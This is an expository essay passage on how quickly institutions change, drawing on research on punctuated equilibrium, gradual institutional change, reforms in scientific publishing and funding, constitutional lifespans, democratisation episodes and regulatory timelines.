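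The bodies that must approve a reform rarely decide independently. If all five follow the same opinion polls and always agree or refuse together, a 70% chance that each agrees means a 70% chance that the reform passes each year, and the expected wait falls to about 17 months. But if two parties each refuse whatever the other supports, the reform may never pass, even if each agrees to it every other year.

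The wait also depends on whether decisions last from one year to the next. If a body that has agreed once stays committed, the expected wait at 70% falls from six years to about 2.4, so a reformer can gain a lot by collecting consents one at a time and getting them in writing. Refusals can last too, and if the same minister says no every year, the 17% is far too high and the wait lasts until that minister leaves office.

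### Sudden breaks

A critical juncture is a short period when the usual constraints on institutional change relax and people's choices have lasting effects. In the illustration, this is the year when all five chances jump. The effects last because of increasing returns. As people invest in the new arrangement, it soon becomes as hard to leave as the old one was. Pierson adds that a small event can also set a path if it comes early enough, while a large shock that comes late may change nothing.

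Junctures make bad reforms easier as well as good ones. They are also hard to use in forecasts, because people identify them largely by their lasting effects, which nobody can see at the time.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which explains how policy can change suddenly without a war or a revolution. They argue that policy mostly moves in small steps, with occasional large jumps, because policymakers can deal with only a few issues at once. They respond too little to the rest, and the problems build up. When one of these problems finally gets their attention, they have years of neglect to make up for and may overreact.

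Budgets offer a way to test this. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to many separate signals of need, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Actual budgets show more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones than a bell curve would. L-kurtosis, one measure of this shape, is 0.123 for a bell curve but was about 0.58 for yearly changes in 60 categories of the US federal budget between 1947 and 2014.

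*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared countries and concluded that the general shape of the distribution of budget changes probably comes from how people and organisations process information. It linked the differences between countries to differences in formal institutions. "Law" may be too strong a word. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) urged caution about claims that budgets follow a power law, a specific formula for how quickly large changes become rarer. Bryan Jones worked on both papers, which makes the caution more persuasive. The caution concerns the exact formula, so large jumps could still be far more common than a bell curve allows.

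Political systems may differ in how abruptly they change. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that Brazil's budgets became modestly less punctuated (less prone to long periods of stability broken by large changes) with the transition to democracy. They attribute this to democracies processing more information and having a wider range of priorities. But Brazil changed in many ways at once, so this single case can't establish the cause.

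Spending is also only indirect evidence about institutions. Williamson's scheme places it at the bottom level, where change is continuous. A legislature can triple a budget without changing any rule about who decides. Limited attention should affect rules too, but budgets are where researchers can count its effects.

### Change without a break

Institutions can also change a great deal without a crisis or a dramatic vote. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) describes four ways this happens, building on earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen. Which of the four to expect depends on how strong the vetoes are and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

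| Form | What happens | Example | Expected where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions in China draw people away from state-controlled ones | Vetoes are weak, discretion is low |
| Layering | People add new rules to the old ones | A school system keeps its neighbourhood schools but adds vouchers | Vetoes are strong, discretion is low |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but new conditions change their effect | Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone as voters moved to the cities | Vetoes are strong, discretion is high |
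| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them for a new purpose | New leaders turned the YMCA from a religious mission towards community work | Vetoes are weak, discretion is high |

Much institutional change comes from how rules are interpreted and enforced. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created an equal employment commission that was weak more or less by design, because the measure had nearly failed in Congress. As Mahoney and Thelen recount, the commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. Together they created one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

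When a technology spreads quickly, drift is the form of change to watch, because it needs nobody's consent. If journal editors keep their rules while reviewers submit verdicts written by AI, peer review has drifted without anyone having had a chance to veto the change. Correcting it would still require the five consents in the illustration. Strong vetoes can therefore preserve a rule's wording while its effect changes, sometimes to the advantage of those who hold the vetoes, as Japan's ruling party benefited from the old districts.

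The scheme is more useful for classifying changes than for predicting how quickly they will happen. Layering might transform a school system in five years or in fifty, and almost any change will fit one of the four forms once it has happened.

### What each view predicts for ten years

Scholars disagree about which kind of change shapes institutions most. According to Capoccia, recent research has turned to explaining institutional change, and theories of gradual change from within have become highly influential.

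A scholar who stresses sudden breaks would expect most formal rules to change little in ten years unless there was a crisis. In a crisis, a legislature might rewrite several of them within a year or two and then leave them alone for a long time. A scholar who stresses gradual change would expect no such turning point. The old statutes would still be in force at the end of the decade, but they would have been amended and quietly reinterpreted, and the institution might work quite differently.

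The US budget record gives some support to both. About 65% of the yearly changes belonged to runs of four or more years in which spending moved in one direction, apart from brief reversals. Steady movement adds up, with a median total increase of 112% in the growing runs of that length and 31% in shorter ones. But extreme jumps were just as common in the long runs as in the short ones (L-kurtosis of 0.584 and 0.574). About a fifth of the long growing runs produced some 80% of the group's total percentage growth, and the largest of them combined sustained increases with one or more very large jumps.

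Drug regulation in the United States followed a similar pattern. The Food and Drug Administration gained major powers in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed patients, and again in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. In between, its staff slowly built the expertise and the scientific case for stronger regulation. Someone who studied only 1945 to 1955 would have seen no abrupt change and missed what this preparation was for.

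If breaks of this size came once every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one in any given decade would be roughly one in three. Transformative AI could raise those odds considerably, because a century's worth of new technology in ten years would probably bring more shocks. But according to the theory of limited attention, a legislature can deal with only a few issues at once. It would face many at the same time, and might overreact to the one in the headlines while its other rules fell out of date.

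## How fast science has changed its own rules

In science, journals, funders and hiring committees each set their own rules, so even a change that nobody opposes can take decades to spread. But governments have sometimes reorganised research within months, and in 2020 many biologists changed how they shared results in less time than a journal usually takes to publish a paper.

The table shows how long eight changes took. Where possible, it gives the response time, which is the time from public recognition of a problem to a working rule or body that deals with it. For refereeing and preprints, nobody announced a problem on a particular date, so the table shows how long the practice took to spread from an early user to a later one.

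| Change | Start | Working rule or body | Time | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts referee every paper | 1893: the *British Medical Journal* reviews submissions systematically | 1973: *Nature* does the same | 80 years | It became the norm |
| Biologists post papers before review | 1991: physicists get the arXiv server | 2013: bioRxiv opens | 22 years | The servers, and growing use |
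| Papers are free to read | 2002: the Budapest statement calls for it | 2008: the largest US medical funder requires it within a year of publication | 6 years | The rule, which became stricter in 2025 |
| Journals accept studies before the results are known | 1975: a psychologist describes the bias this would prevent | 2013: the first journals offer it | 38 years | A minority of journals offer it |
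| Funders award some grants by lottery | 1998: a writer proposes it | 2010s: small trials | 15 to 20 years | Still uncommon |
| The US mobilises scientists for war | May 1940: Germany invades France | June 1940: a national research committee | Under 2 months | Government research contracts with universities |
| The US responds to Sputnik | October 1957: the launch | February to September 1958: two agencies and an education law | 4 to 11 months | Both agencies |
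| Scientists share COVID-19 results early | January 2020: the World Health Organization declares an emergency | April 2020: more than 6,000 preprints | 3 months | The servers, but not the faster journal review |

Some of the start dates are debatable, as Ogburn's were. Counting from the scandals of 2011 would cut the delay in the fourth row from 38 years to two. The table also leaves out reforms proposed but never adopted, because they have no end date, so typical delays in science are probably longer than the slow cases suggest.

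### How refereeing became compulsory

The historian Melinda Baldwin found in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of “Peer Review”* (2018) that editors and funders treated referee reports as optional through the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth. Einstein was surprised and offended when an American journal sent one of his papers to a referee in 1936 (Baldwin 2017). Many scientists now assume that journals have always sent papers to outside experts.

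Historians disagree about where peer review began. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, objected to Baldwin's account of the early Royal Society and cited the Society's council minutes from March 1665. He distinguished establishing the idea of peer review from applying it systematically, and most of the delay came between the two.

The *British Medical Journal* began reviewing submissions systematically as early as 1893, according to *Emerging trends in peer review*. *Biomedical publishing* reports that *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* did not routinely use outside referees until after the 1950s. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research* dates the change at *The Lancet* to 1976. The two British journals shared many readers but adopted the practice 83 years apart.

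A single journal could change its rules quickly. For decades, *Nature*'s editors generally accepted a paper without review if the right people recommended it. John Maddox, who took over in the 1960s, sped up reviewing but kept the right to print whatever interested him. David Davies became editor in 1973 and made outside refereeing a condition of publication. The change required only the editor's consent, but earlier editors had little reason to give it because *Nature* was already respected without the rule.

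*Emerging trends in peer review* attributes the spread of peer review to the growth of science after the Second World War and to the photocopier, which made it easy to send papers out. Baldwin gives more weight to politics. In the 1970s, after a series of attacks on science funding, American scientists needed to show that they were accountable for public money without letting outsiders judge their work, and review by fellow experts let them do that. The timing supports Baldwin's account, since the Xerox 914 photocopier had been on sale for over a decade when *Nature* changed its rule. But she describes pressure in the United States, and *Nature* and *The Lancet* are British, so their editors may have been responding to their workload or following their American authors.

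### Preprints and free access

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review. Physicists have shared preprints through arXiv since Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991, but biologists had no large server of their own until 2013. They could have copied the technology much earlier, but an author who posted early risked rejection by a journal or hiring committee that disapproved. The same kind of risk keeps young researchers submitting to overpriced journals.

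bioRxiv reduced that risk by arranging with journals for authors to post a preprint as they submitted the paper. Habits still changed slowly. During the Zika and Ebola epidemics of 2014 to 2016, funders explicitly encouraged scientists to share data before publication. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, found only 78 preprints on Zika and 10 on Ebola on bioRxiv over the whole of the two epidemics.

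The campaign to make papers free to read online, known as open access, moved faster once a funder took it up. The Budapest Open Access Initiative set out the campaign's aims in February 2002. From 2008, American law required researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to make their papers free within a year of publication. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to end that delay, and the NIH did so in July 2025, 23 years after the Budapest statement.

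Publishers that depended on subscriptions had good reason to resist. But a funder can delay a researcher's next grant, which gives its rules a force that the AI disclosure policies in He and Bu's sample lacked.

### The replication crisis

In 1975 the social psychologist Anthony Greenwald described how researchers in his field favoured positive results. They were more likely to submit a study if they had found an effect, and they relabelled disappointing early data as a "pilot".

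Suppose psychologists test 10 true hypotheses and 200 false ones, and each false one has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test by luck. About 10 false hypotheses will pass. If all the true ones pass too and journals publish only the successes, about half of the published findings will be wrong.

Other prominent researchers repeated the warning over the next three decades, with little effect on practice. In 2011 Diederik Stapel, a well-known social psychologist, turned out to have fabricated data on a large scale. That same year, Daryl Bem used the field's standard methods and reported evidence that people can sense the future. Bem's paper was arguably more troubling, since nobody suspected fraud.

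A group of 270 researchers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments. In 2015 they reported that 36 of the replications had statistically significant results, compared with 97 of the originals, and that the average effect was about half as large. Critics at Harvard and the University of Virginia replied that the replications had too little statistical power and often departed from the original methods, so the project underestimated how reliable psychology was.

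The main new rule to come out of this was the Registered Report, in which researchers submit their question and method before they collect any data. If referees approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. By 2022, more than 300 of the world's tens of thousands of journals offered the format, but that figure doesn't show how many authors chose it. The political scientist Kevin Munger describes a wider change in social science, in which standards of evidence have become stricter in seminars and peer review, and some journals have made preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan in advance) mandatory.

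It is harder to establish whether the reforms made findings more reliable. A prominent 2020 study seemed to show that experiments run to the new standards replicated very well. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2023 and retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors said they had preregistered analyses that they had not.

Funding also came late. Brian Nosek, the psychologist who did most to organise the reforms, applied to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation in 2007 and 2008 and got nothing. A private foundation later gave $5.25 million. Nosek told The Psychologist that his small laboratory project became a non-profit, the Center for Open Science, within two months of funders starting to call.

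### War and Sputnik

In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, took President Roosevelt a short proposal for a committee to organise research for the war. Roosevelt approved it that month and added a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a year later. Both bodies signed contracts with universities and companies instead of relying on government laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a radar laboratory under this system before the end of 1940.

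The president could create both bodies by order, but the permanent foundation Bush proposed in July 1945 to support peacetime research needed Congress's approval. President Truman vetoed one version in 1947 because it gave him too little control over the foundation, and the National Science Foundation was not created until May 1950. That took almost five years, compared with weeks for Bush's wartime committee, even though the war had already shown what the system could do. The wartime office closed in 1947, but the government kept paying universities to do its research.

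The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, the following February. In July 1958 President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, and in September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and science teaching. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year.

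Much of what Congress passed already existed in some form. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915, and supporters of federal aid for education had been bringing bills to Congress for years. Sputnik persuaded enough members to vote for the changes. Congress acted quickly, but the changes lasted. Both agencies still exist, and the student loans continued under another name until 2017.

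### Publishing in a pandemic

Biomedical papers usually take more than five months from submission to publication, which is too slow for an epidemic. Of the studies about SARS, 93% came out after the epidemic had ended, according to a count cited in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*.

Scientists responded to COVID-19 much faster. Fraser and colleagues counted more than 125,000 papers on the disease published within ten months of the first confirmed case. Of these, 30,260 were preprints, including 10,232 on bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv. On those two servers, 85% of corresponding authors who posted COVID preprints had never posted there before, compared with 69% of those who posted on other subjects. Preprints were therefore already attracting many newcomers, and the pandemic sped up that change.

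Journals also sped up their handling of COVID papers. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* cites a median of six days from submission to acceptance for these papers. Fraser and colleagues measured the time from the posting of a preprint to its publication in a journal, and found a median of 68 days for COVID papers and 116 for others. Both of their medians are too low because the count stopped in October 2020 and missed papers published later. Papers on other subjects took about as long as they had in 2019, so editors had given COVID papers priority without speeding up review in general.

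The early papers were less thorough, at least in length. The median COVID preprint on bioRxiv had 3,965 words, compared with 5,427 for other preprints. One COVID preprint claiming a link between the virus and HIV attracted more than 16,000 tweets. Other scientists criticised it so heavily in public that its authors withdrew it within three days, far sooner than a journal would normally have reached a decision. Few preprints get that much attention, though, and a dull paper with a serious error could easily have stayed up.

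It is unclear how far the pandemic changed publishing norms. Preprints made up about 35% of COVID publications at the end of April 2020 and about 25% by the end of October. *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* reports that preprints preceded only 2–7% of the COVID articles that journals published from 2020 to 2023. The lower figure is the better measure of change because it excludes preprints that never reached a journal. Databases can fail to link a preprint to its journal article if the title changed, so the true share may be higher, but most researchers evidently still published in journals without posting a preprint first. Publishers also made many COVID papers free to read, in some cases only for the duration of the pandemic.

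### Whether change waits for a generation to die

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds. If the rules of science changed the same way, ten years would be very little time, because with 40-year careers and steady recruitment, only a quarter of scientists would be new by the end of the decade.

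David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They recorded when each of 67 British scientists, all adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, accepted that species evolve. Most did so within ten years. Those who still rejected evolution after that tended to be older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. The study covers one theory in one country, and its sample includes only scientists who left some record of their opinion. Still, it is good evidence that a scientific community can change its mind without waiting for a new generation.

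*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied who enters a field rather than who accepts an idea. It tracked the number of papers in the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely, and compared these with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, the number of papers by their collaborators fell steeply. The number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average, and these papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

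An increase of 8.6% is real but modest. A field with 100 papers a year from outsiders would get about 109. The outsiders also drew on different earlier work, and seemed reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

The two results are compatible, because established scientists can accept a new idea and still discourage newcomers from proposing the next one. Neither study tested whether senior scientists delay changes to rules, although they often edit the journals and sit on the panels that would have to make those changes.

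### Whether science can reform itself

In October 2022 Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu published *A Vision of Metascience*, a long essay on how science changes its own practices (metascience is the study of how science works). They argue that science is good at replacing ideas but bad at replacing its "social processes", such as peer review, hiring and grantmaking. Einstein could overturn physics while working in a patent office, but a graduate student with a much better way to fund research has no comparable route to displacing the US National Institutes of Health.

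They give four reasons:

- A few large funders and universities control most of the resources, and nobody designed them for radical change.
- Many practices belong to no one, so no single person can change them.
- Scientists who try something unusual worry about how future employers will judge them and their students.
- A new institution that does excellent research does not grow as a result, as a successful company would.

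The last point is the most original, because it explains why founding a better institute seldom reforms other institutes. Even the new institute's staff tend to keep publishing in the usual journals, in case they need jobs elsewhere.

Nielsen and Qiu describe the result as "near stasis". One of their examples is the grant lottery, which picks at random among applications that pass a basic check. The journalist Daniel Greenberg suggested it in 1998, but funders first ran small trials in the 2010s. They also point out that only one university dropped out of the top ten in the Shanghai ranking between 2003 and 2022, while the list of the largest technology companies changed almost completely. The ranking is weak evidence because it counts Nobel prizes that may be decades old, so it would move slowly even if universities were changing fast.

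The wartime and Sputnik cases fit most of the argument. Scientists such as Bush helped to design the new bodies, but a president or Congress had to create them, and many of the profession's habits stayed the same despite the new money. *Nature*, for example, printed papers on a trusted recommendation before the war and long after it. But these cases complicate the complaint about centralised control, since Roosevelt could reorganise American research in weeks only because so few people had to agree.

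COVID-19 is a harder case for Nielsen and Qiu. Nobody could order the world's biologists to post preprints, yet tens of thousands appeared within months. medRxiv, which had opened only in 2019, hosted more of them than any other server, so a new institution did grow because it was useful. Nielsen and Qiu do allow that a deep crisis can make broad change possible once the tools exist, and both conditions held in 2020. medRxiv also had the backing of Yale and the publisher BMJ, neither of them an outsider. And a scientist could post a preprint without giving up the journal article that would count for her next job.

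That last condition probably explains more than the crisis does. Scientists changed quickly when each could act alone and give up little, but slowly when they had to give up something that employers or funders still rewarded. Nielsen and Qiu partly anticipate this by limiting their claim to practices the community shares. But the claim may then be hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any fast change to a crisis or say the practice was never shared.

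Relying on a crisis also gives a lot of power to whoever responds to it. If a government can create an agency in four months, it can presumably dismantle one about as fast. Soon after the release of plans to cut research funding, an opinion article in Undark (2025) argued that American politicians were using long-standing, widely shared criticisms of science to justify tearing it down.

Nielsen and Qiu hope that better evidence will let reformers win without a crisis, as it lets a new theory win. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, a reply to their essay, doubts that reformers' success in psychology will carry over. Psychologists could repeat an experiment to see whether the result held, which settled an argument that decades of criticism had not, but funders have no equivalent test.

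The biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose work led to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, had her grant applications rejected repeatedly in the 1990s, and the harm done by those rejections became clear only in 2020. Faster research might shorten the time it takes to learn whether a funding decision was good. At the old pace, if a funder began a careful trial today of a new way to award grants, it might still not know by the end of the decade whether it had chosen better projects.

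## How fast political orders have changed

The governments that reorganised science within weeks of a shock did not change their own political orders. Well-known cases are a poor guide to how long such change takes, because people remember revolutions and mostly forget failed reforms. Researchers have collected more systematic data on how long constitutions last, how attempts at democracy turn out, and how long one American agency takes to write a safety rule.

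### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to date every new constitution, amendment and suspension in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 constitutions, 192 of them still in force. Leaving out those 192 would make constitutions seem shorter-lived than they are, because the most durable ones are the most likely to still be in force. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

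Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. About 7% end before their second birthday. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median at 19 years. With that median, if the risk were the same every year, a constitution would have about a 31% chance of ending in any given decade. The average life is 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. These averages fall within the 10 to 100 years that Williamson gave for changes in formal rules, mostly near the bottom.

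A new constitution does not always mean a new political order. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, and by this account its government stayed authoritarian while it wrote them. Chile returned to democracy without a new constitution, although it significantly amended the one that General Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980. Only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. Counting new constitutions also leaves out the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution, and misses changes that judges make by reinterpreting an existing text.

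Constitutions that are easy to amend last much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a flexible constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for a rigid one. Two of the three scholars later said that Norway's 1814 constitution has lasted because it is easy to amend, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). The article also reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years.

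Most amendments are small, however. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a constitution before and after a year of amendments is 0.98, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. A flexible constitution may therefore survive through many minor repairs that never alter the basic arrangement of power. Countries with settled politics may also feel safe enough to write flexible rules, in which case flexibility would explain less of their constitutions' survival.

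### How long democracy takes to arrive or collapse

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries' elections, courts, media and other institutions. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, uses V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, to find periods of sustained change. An episode starts when a country's score moves by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total movement reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stalls for five years or reverses sharply. The paper identifies 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, including failed attempts at democracy.

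Of 371 attempts to liberalise an autocracy with a known outcome, 145 (39%) produced a democracy and the rest failed. Of the failures, 123 went into reverse, 87 stalled with elections that were not free and fair, and 16 met the minimum standard for democracy but slipped back before a founding election. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a success rate of 70% on a different measure, so the proportion depends heavily on how researchers define an attempt.

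Democracies in decline seldom recover before they break down. Of 84 declines with a known outcome, 65 ended in breakdown. Turkey's decline began in 2007 and ended in breakdown in 2014. But the V-Dem Institute reports that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were followed by a breakdown and then a return to democracy. In most of these cases, the country turned back toward democracy within about five years of the start of the decline. A country can therefore lose its democracy and begin to restore it within ten years, helped by voters, judges and parties who remember how the old rules worked.

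The thresholds in this method and the expert ratings are both matters of judgement. Maerz and colleagues found that an older data set, which sorts countries into democracies and autocracies, recorded a transition in only 62 of their 145 successful episodes. Researchers who disagree about whether a country became a democracy will also disagree about how long the change took.

### How long an ordinary rule takes

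Most rules people live under are not in a constitution. In the United States, Congress typically passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the details. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, writes workplace standards on matters such as scaffolding and asbestos. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long OSHA took to develop 58 significant standards completed between 1981 and 2010.

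GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that a standard took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public notice to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. An agency that began a rule in October 2026 and worked at the average pace would finish it in the summer of 2034.

On average, OSHA took about 54 months to publish a proposed standard, more than half the time it took to issue a final one. Courts require the agency to show that every affected industry can meet a standard, technically and financially. Its staff visit workplaces to collect this evidence, but usually only with the employer's consent. Designing an industry survey and getting another office to approve it takes at least a year.

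Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. But Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so deadlines may not be the only reason they were faster. Speed also had a drawback. The 15-month standard updated exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, and a federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each chemical's limit separately.

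The average would be longer if it included unfinished rules. When GAO published its study, OSHA had been working on a silica dust rule since 1997, and it did not issue the final rule until 2016. The average also counts only from the first official notice, which may come long after people recognise a hazard. But OSHA is unusually slow. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, it takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, which implies that the EPA averages about five years.

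### Reforms that took decades and reforms that took months

The counts give typical durations, but individual reforms show more clearly what people were waiting for. These ten differ greatly in scope. The ozone treaty and the American rescue law of 2020 did not change the political order, while the end of communist rule replaced it.

| Change | Start | Working rule or body | Time | What it needed |
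|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory law | 1802: the first act protects mill apprentices | 1833: an act creates paid inspectors | 31 years | Officials independent of local mill owners |
| Equal votes in Britain | 1832: the first Reform Act | 1928: women vote on the same terms as men | 96 years | Five major acts of Parliament |
| Control of nuclear weapons | August 1945: Hiroshima | July 1968: states sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly 23 years | Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union |
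| Japan's first parliament | January 1868: reformers overthrow the shogun's government | November 1890: the parliament meets | Nearly 23 years | A central government, new taxes and foreign models |
| The US New Deal | March 1933: Roosevelt takes office in a banking crisis | August 1935: the Social Security Act | 29 months | Large majorities in Congress |
| Japan's post-war constitution | September 1945: surrender | May 1947: the constitution takes effect | 20 months | An occupying power and a working civil service |
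| West Germany's constitution | May 1945: surrender | May 1949: the Basic Law | 4 years | Consent of three occupying powers |
| End of communist rule in Czechoslovakia | November 1989: mass protests | June 1990: free elections | 7 months | Soviet troops staying out |
| The ozone treaty | May 1985: scientists report the ozone hole | September 1987: the Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Few producers, and substitutes within reach |
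| US economic rescue | 13 March 2020: a national emergency | 27 March 2020: a $2.2 trillion law | 2 weeks | Agreement between the parties |

Different starting points would change some of these times a lot. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The ozone treaty took 13 years if the count starts with that warning, and the New Deal took almost six if it starts with the stock market crash of 1929.

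Parliament passed its first factory act fairly quickly, but almost nobody enforced it. The act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day and relied on unpaid visitors appointed by local magistrates for enforcement. A second act in 1819 did little better. In 1833 Parliament finally created four paid inspectors to cover the country's textile mills. They struggled at first because the limits on hours depended on a child's age, and many working children had no proof of age. England and Wales did not begin registering births centrally until 1837.

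The vote spread slowly because the people who had political power had to agree to share it. The House of Lords blocked the first reform until the king promised the government that he would appoint enough new members to outvote the opponents. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to more men. In 1918, near the end of the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men and many women over thirty. Britain's political order changed profoundly without a defeat or a revolution, but the change took most of a century.

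Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons almost at once. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The two governments signed a limited ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. By the time they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the number of countries with nuclear weapons had grown from one to five. The treaty aimed to stop that number from rising and took effect in 1970.

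Japan after 1868 is a standard example of rapid modernisation, and some of the changes were very fast. The new government abolished the feudal domains in 1871 and introduced conscription and a new land tax in 1873. It also sent many of its leaders abroad for nearly two years to study Western countries. But the parliament did not meet until 1890, and its powers were limited. Elkins and colleagues describe the 1889 constitution as a way to consolidate authoritarian rule against demands for more democracy.

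After the Second World War, American officials drafted a democratic constitution for Japan in about a week, and the Japanese parliament debated and revised it over the summer of 1946. The occupiers had removed the army's leaders, who might have resisted, but kept the ministries that would have to carry out the reforms. West Germany's founders could draw on Germany's democratic constitution of 1919 and tried to correct its weaknesses, for example by making it harder for parliament to bring down a government without choosing a new one.

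### Shocks, models and the cases that failed

Apart from the ozone treaty, every reform in the table that took less than five years followed a military defeat, a political or economic collapse, or an emergency. Several reformers also had a model to copy. Roosevelt's advisers borrowed from European social insurance, and Czechoslovakia's new leaders could use both Western Europe and their country's democracy of the 1920s and 1930s as models.

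Larger samples give some support to this pattern. Miller (2021), in *Shock to the System*, concludes that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 either followed a major violent shock or came about when an established ruling party democratised through elections. The study covers 139 transitions, and the shocks include coups, civil wars, defeats in war and the withdrawal of a foreign power that had supported the regime (George Washington University, *Shock to the System*, 2021). A shock leaves rulers insecure and gives their opponents an opening. The book describes the best chances for democratisation as "rare, sudden, and entirely unplanned" (quoted in Democracy Paradox, *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization*, 2021).

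The nine-in-ten figure combines two routes, and ruling parties can take the second without a violent shock. Taiwan's ruling party did so, lifting martial law in 1987 and then holding and winning the first direct presidential election in 1996.

Looking only at successful changes also makes shocks seem more powerful than they are. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 suffer a shock in a particular decade. Six of those 20 change their political order, and so does one of the other 80. A historian who studied only the seven changes would find that six of them, or 86%, had followed a shock. But 14 of the 20 shocks led to no change of political order, so a government that expected a crisis to bring reform would usually be wrong.

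Constitutions follow a similar pattern. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution will end and that defeat in war raises it by about half. Still, more than half of constitutions survive such shocks. Foreign occupation also often fails to produce a lasting order. Of 89 occupations in their data, 42 were associated with a new constitution. Their examples include Haiti in 1918, Cambodia in 1981 and Iraq in 2005 as well as Japan in 1946, so someone who knew only the Japanese case would be far too confident in reform by occupation.

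Wars and coups also do not seem to help an attempt at democracy once it is under way. Maerz and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts since 1946. Wars between states occurred during 4% of the successful attempts and almost 9% of the failed ones. Civil conflict was about equally common in both, at 26% and 27%, and coups were somewhat more common in the failed attempts. These findings are compatible with Miller's, because a war that ended just before an attempt began would count as a shock in his study but not in theirs. Together, the results suggest that a shock can make reform possible, but that further violence afterwards does not make success more likely and may make it less likely.

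Attempts at democratisation that succeed for a while may fail later. *Re: Russia* reports that V-Dem counted 110 countries with at least one episode of democratisation between 1970 and 2024. By the end of that period, 60 were democracies and 50 were not. A 1995 list of successful democratisations would have included some that a list made today would leave out.

Some evidence suggests that countries copy their neighbours. The risk that a country's constitution would end rose by about 12% for each new constitution adopted in a neighbouring country in the previous five years. New constitutions worldwide had no such effect. But neighbours often suffer the same wars and economic crises, so they may change for the same reasons without copying one another.

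Some countries have changed important formal rules without a war or collapse. A commission in New Zealand recommended a proportional voting system in 1986, voters approved it in a referendum in 1993, and the first election under it took place in 1996. That reform took ten years and changed how parties gained power, but parliament remained. Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974 after two decades of official inquiries. Neither case suggests that a calm country can carry out a large reform in much less than a decade.

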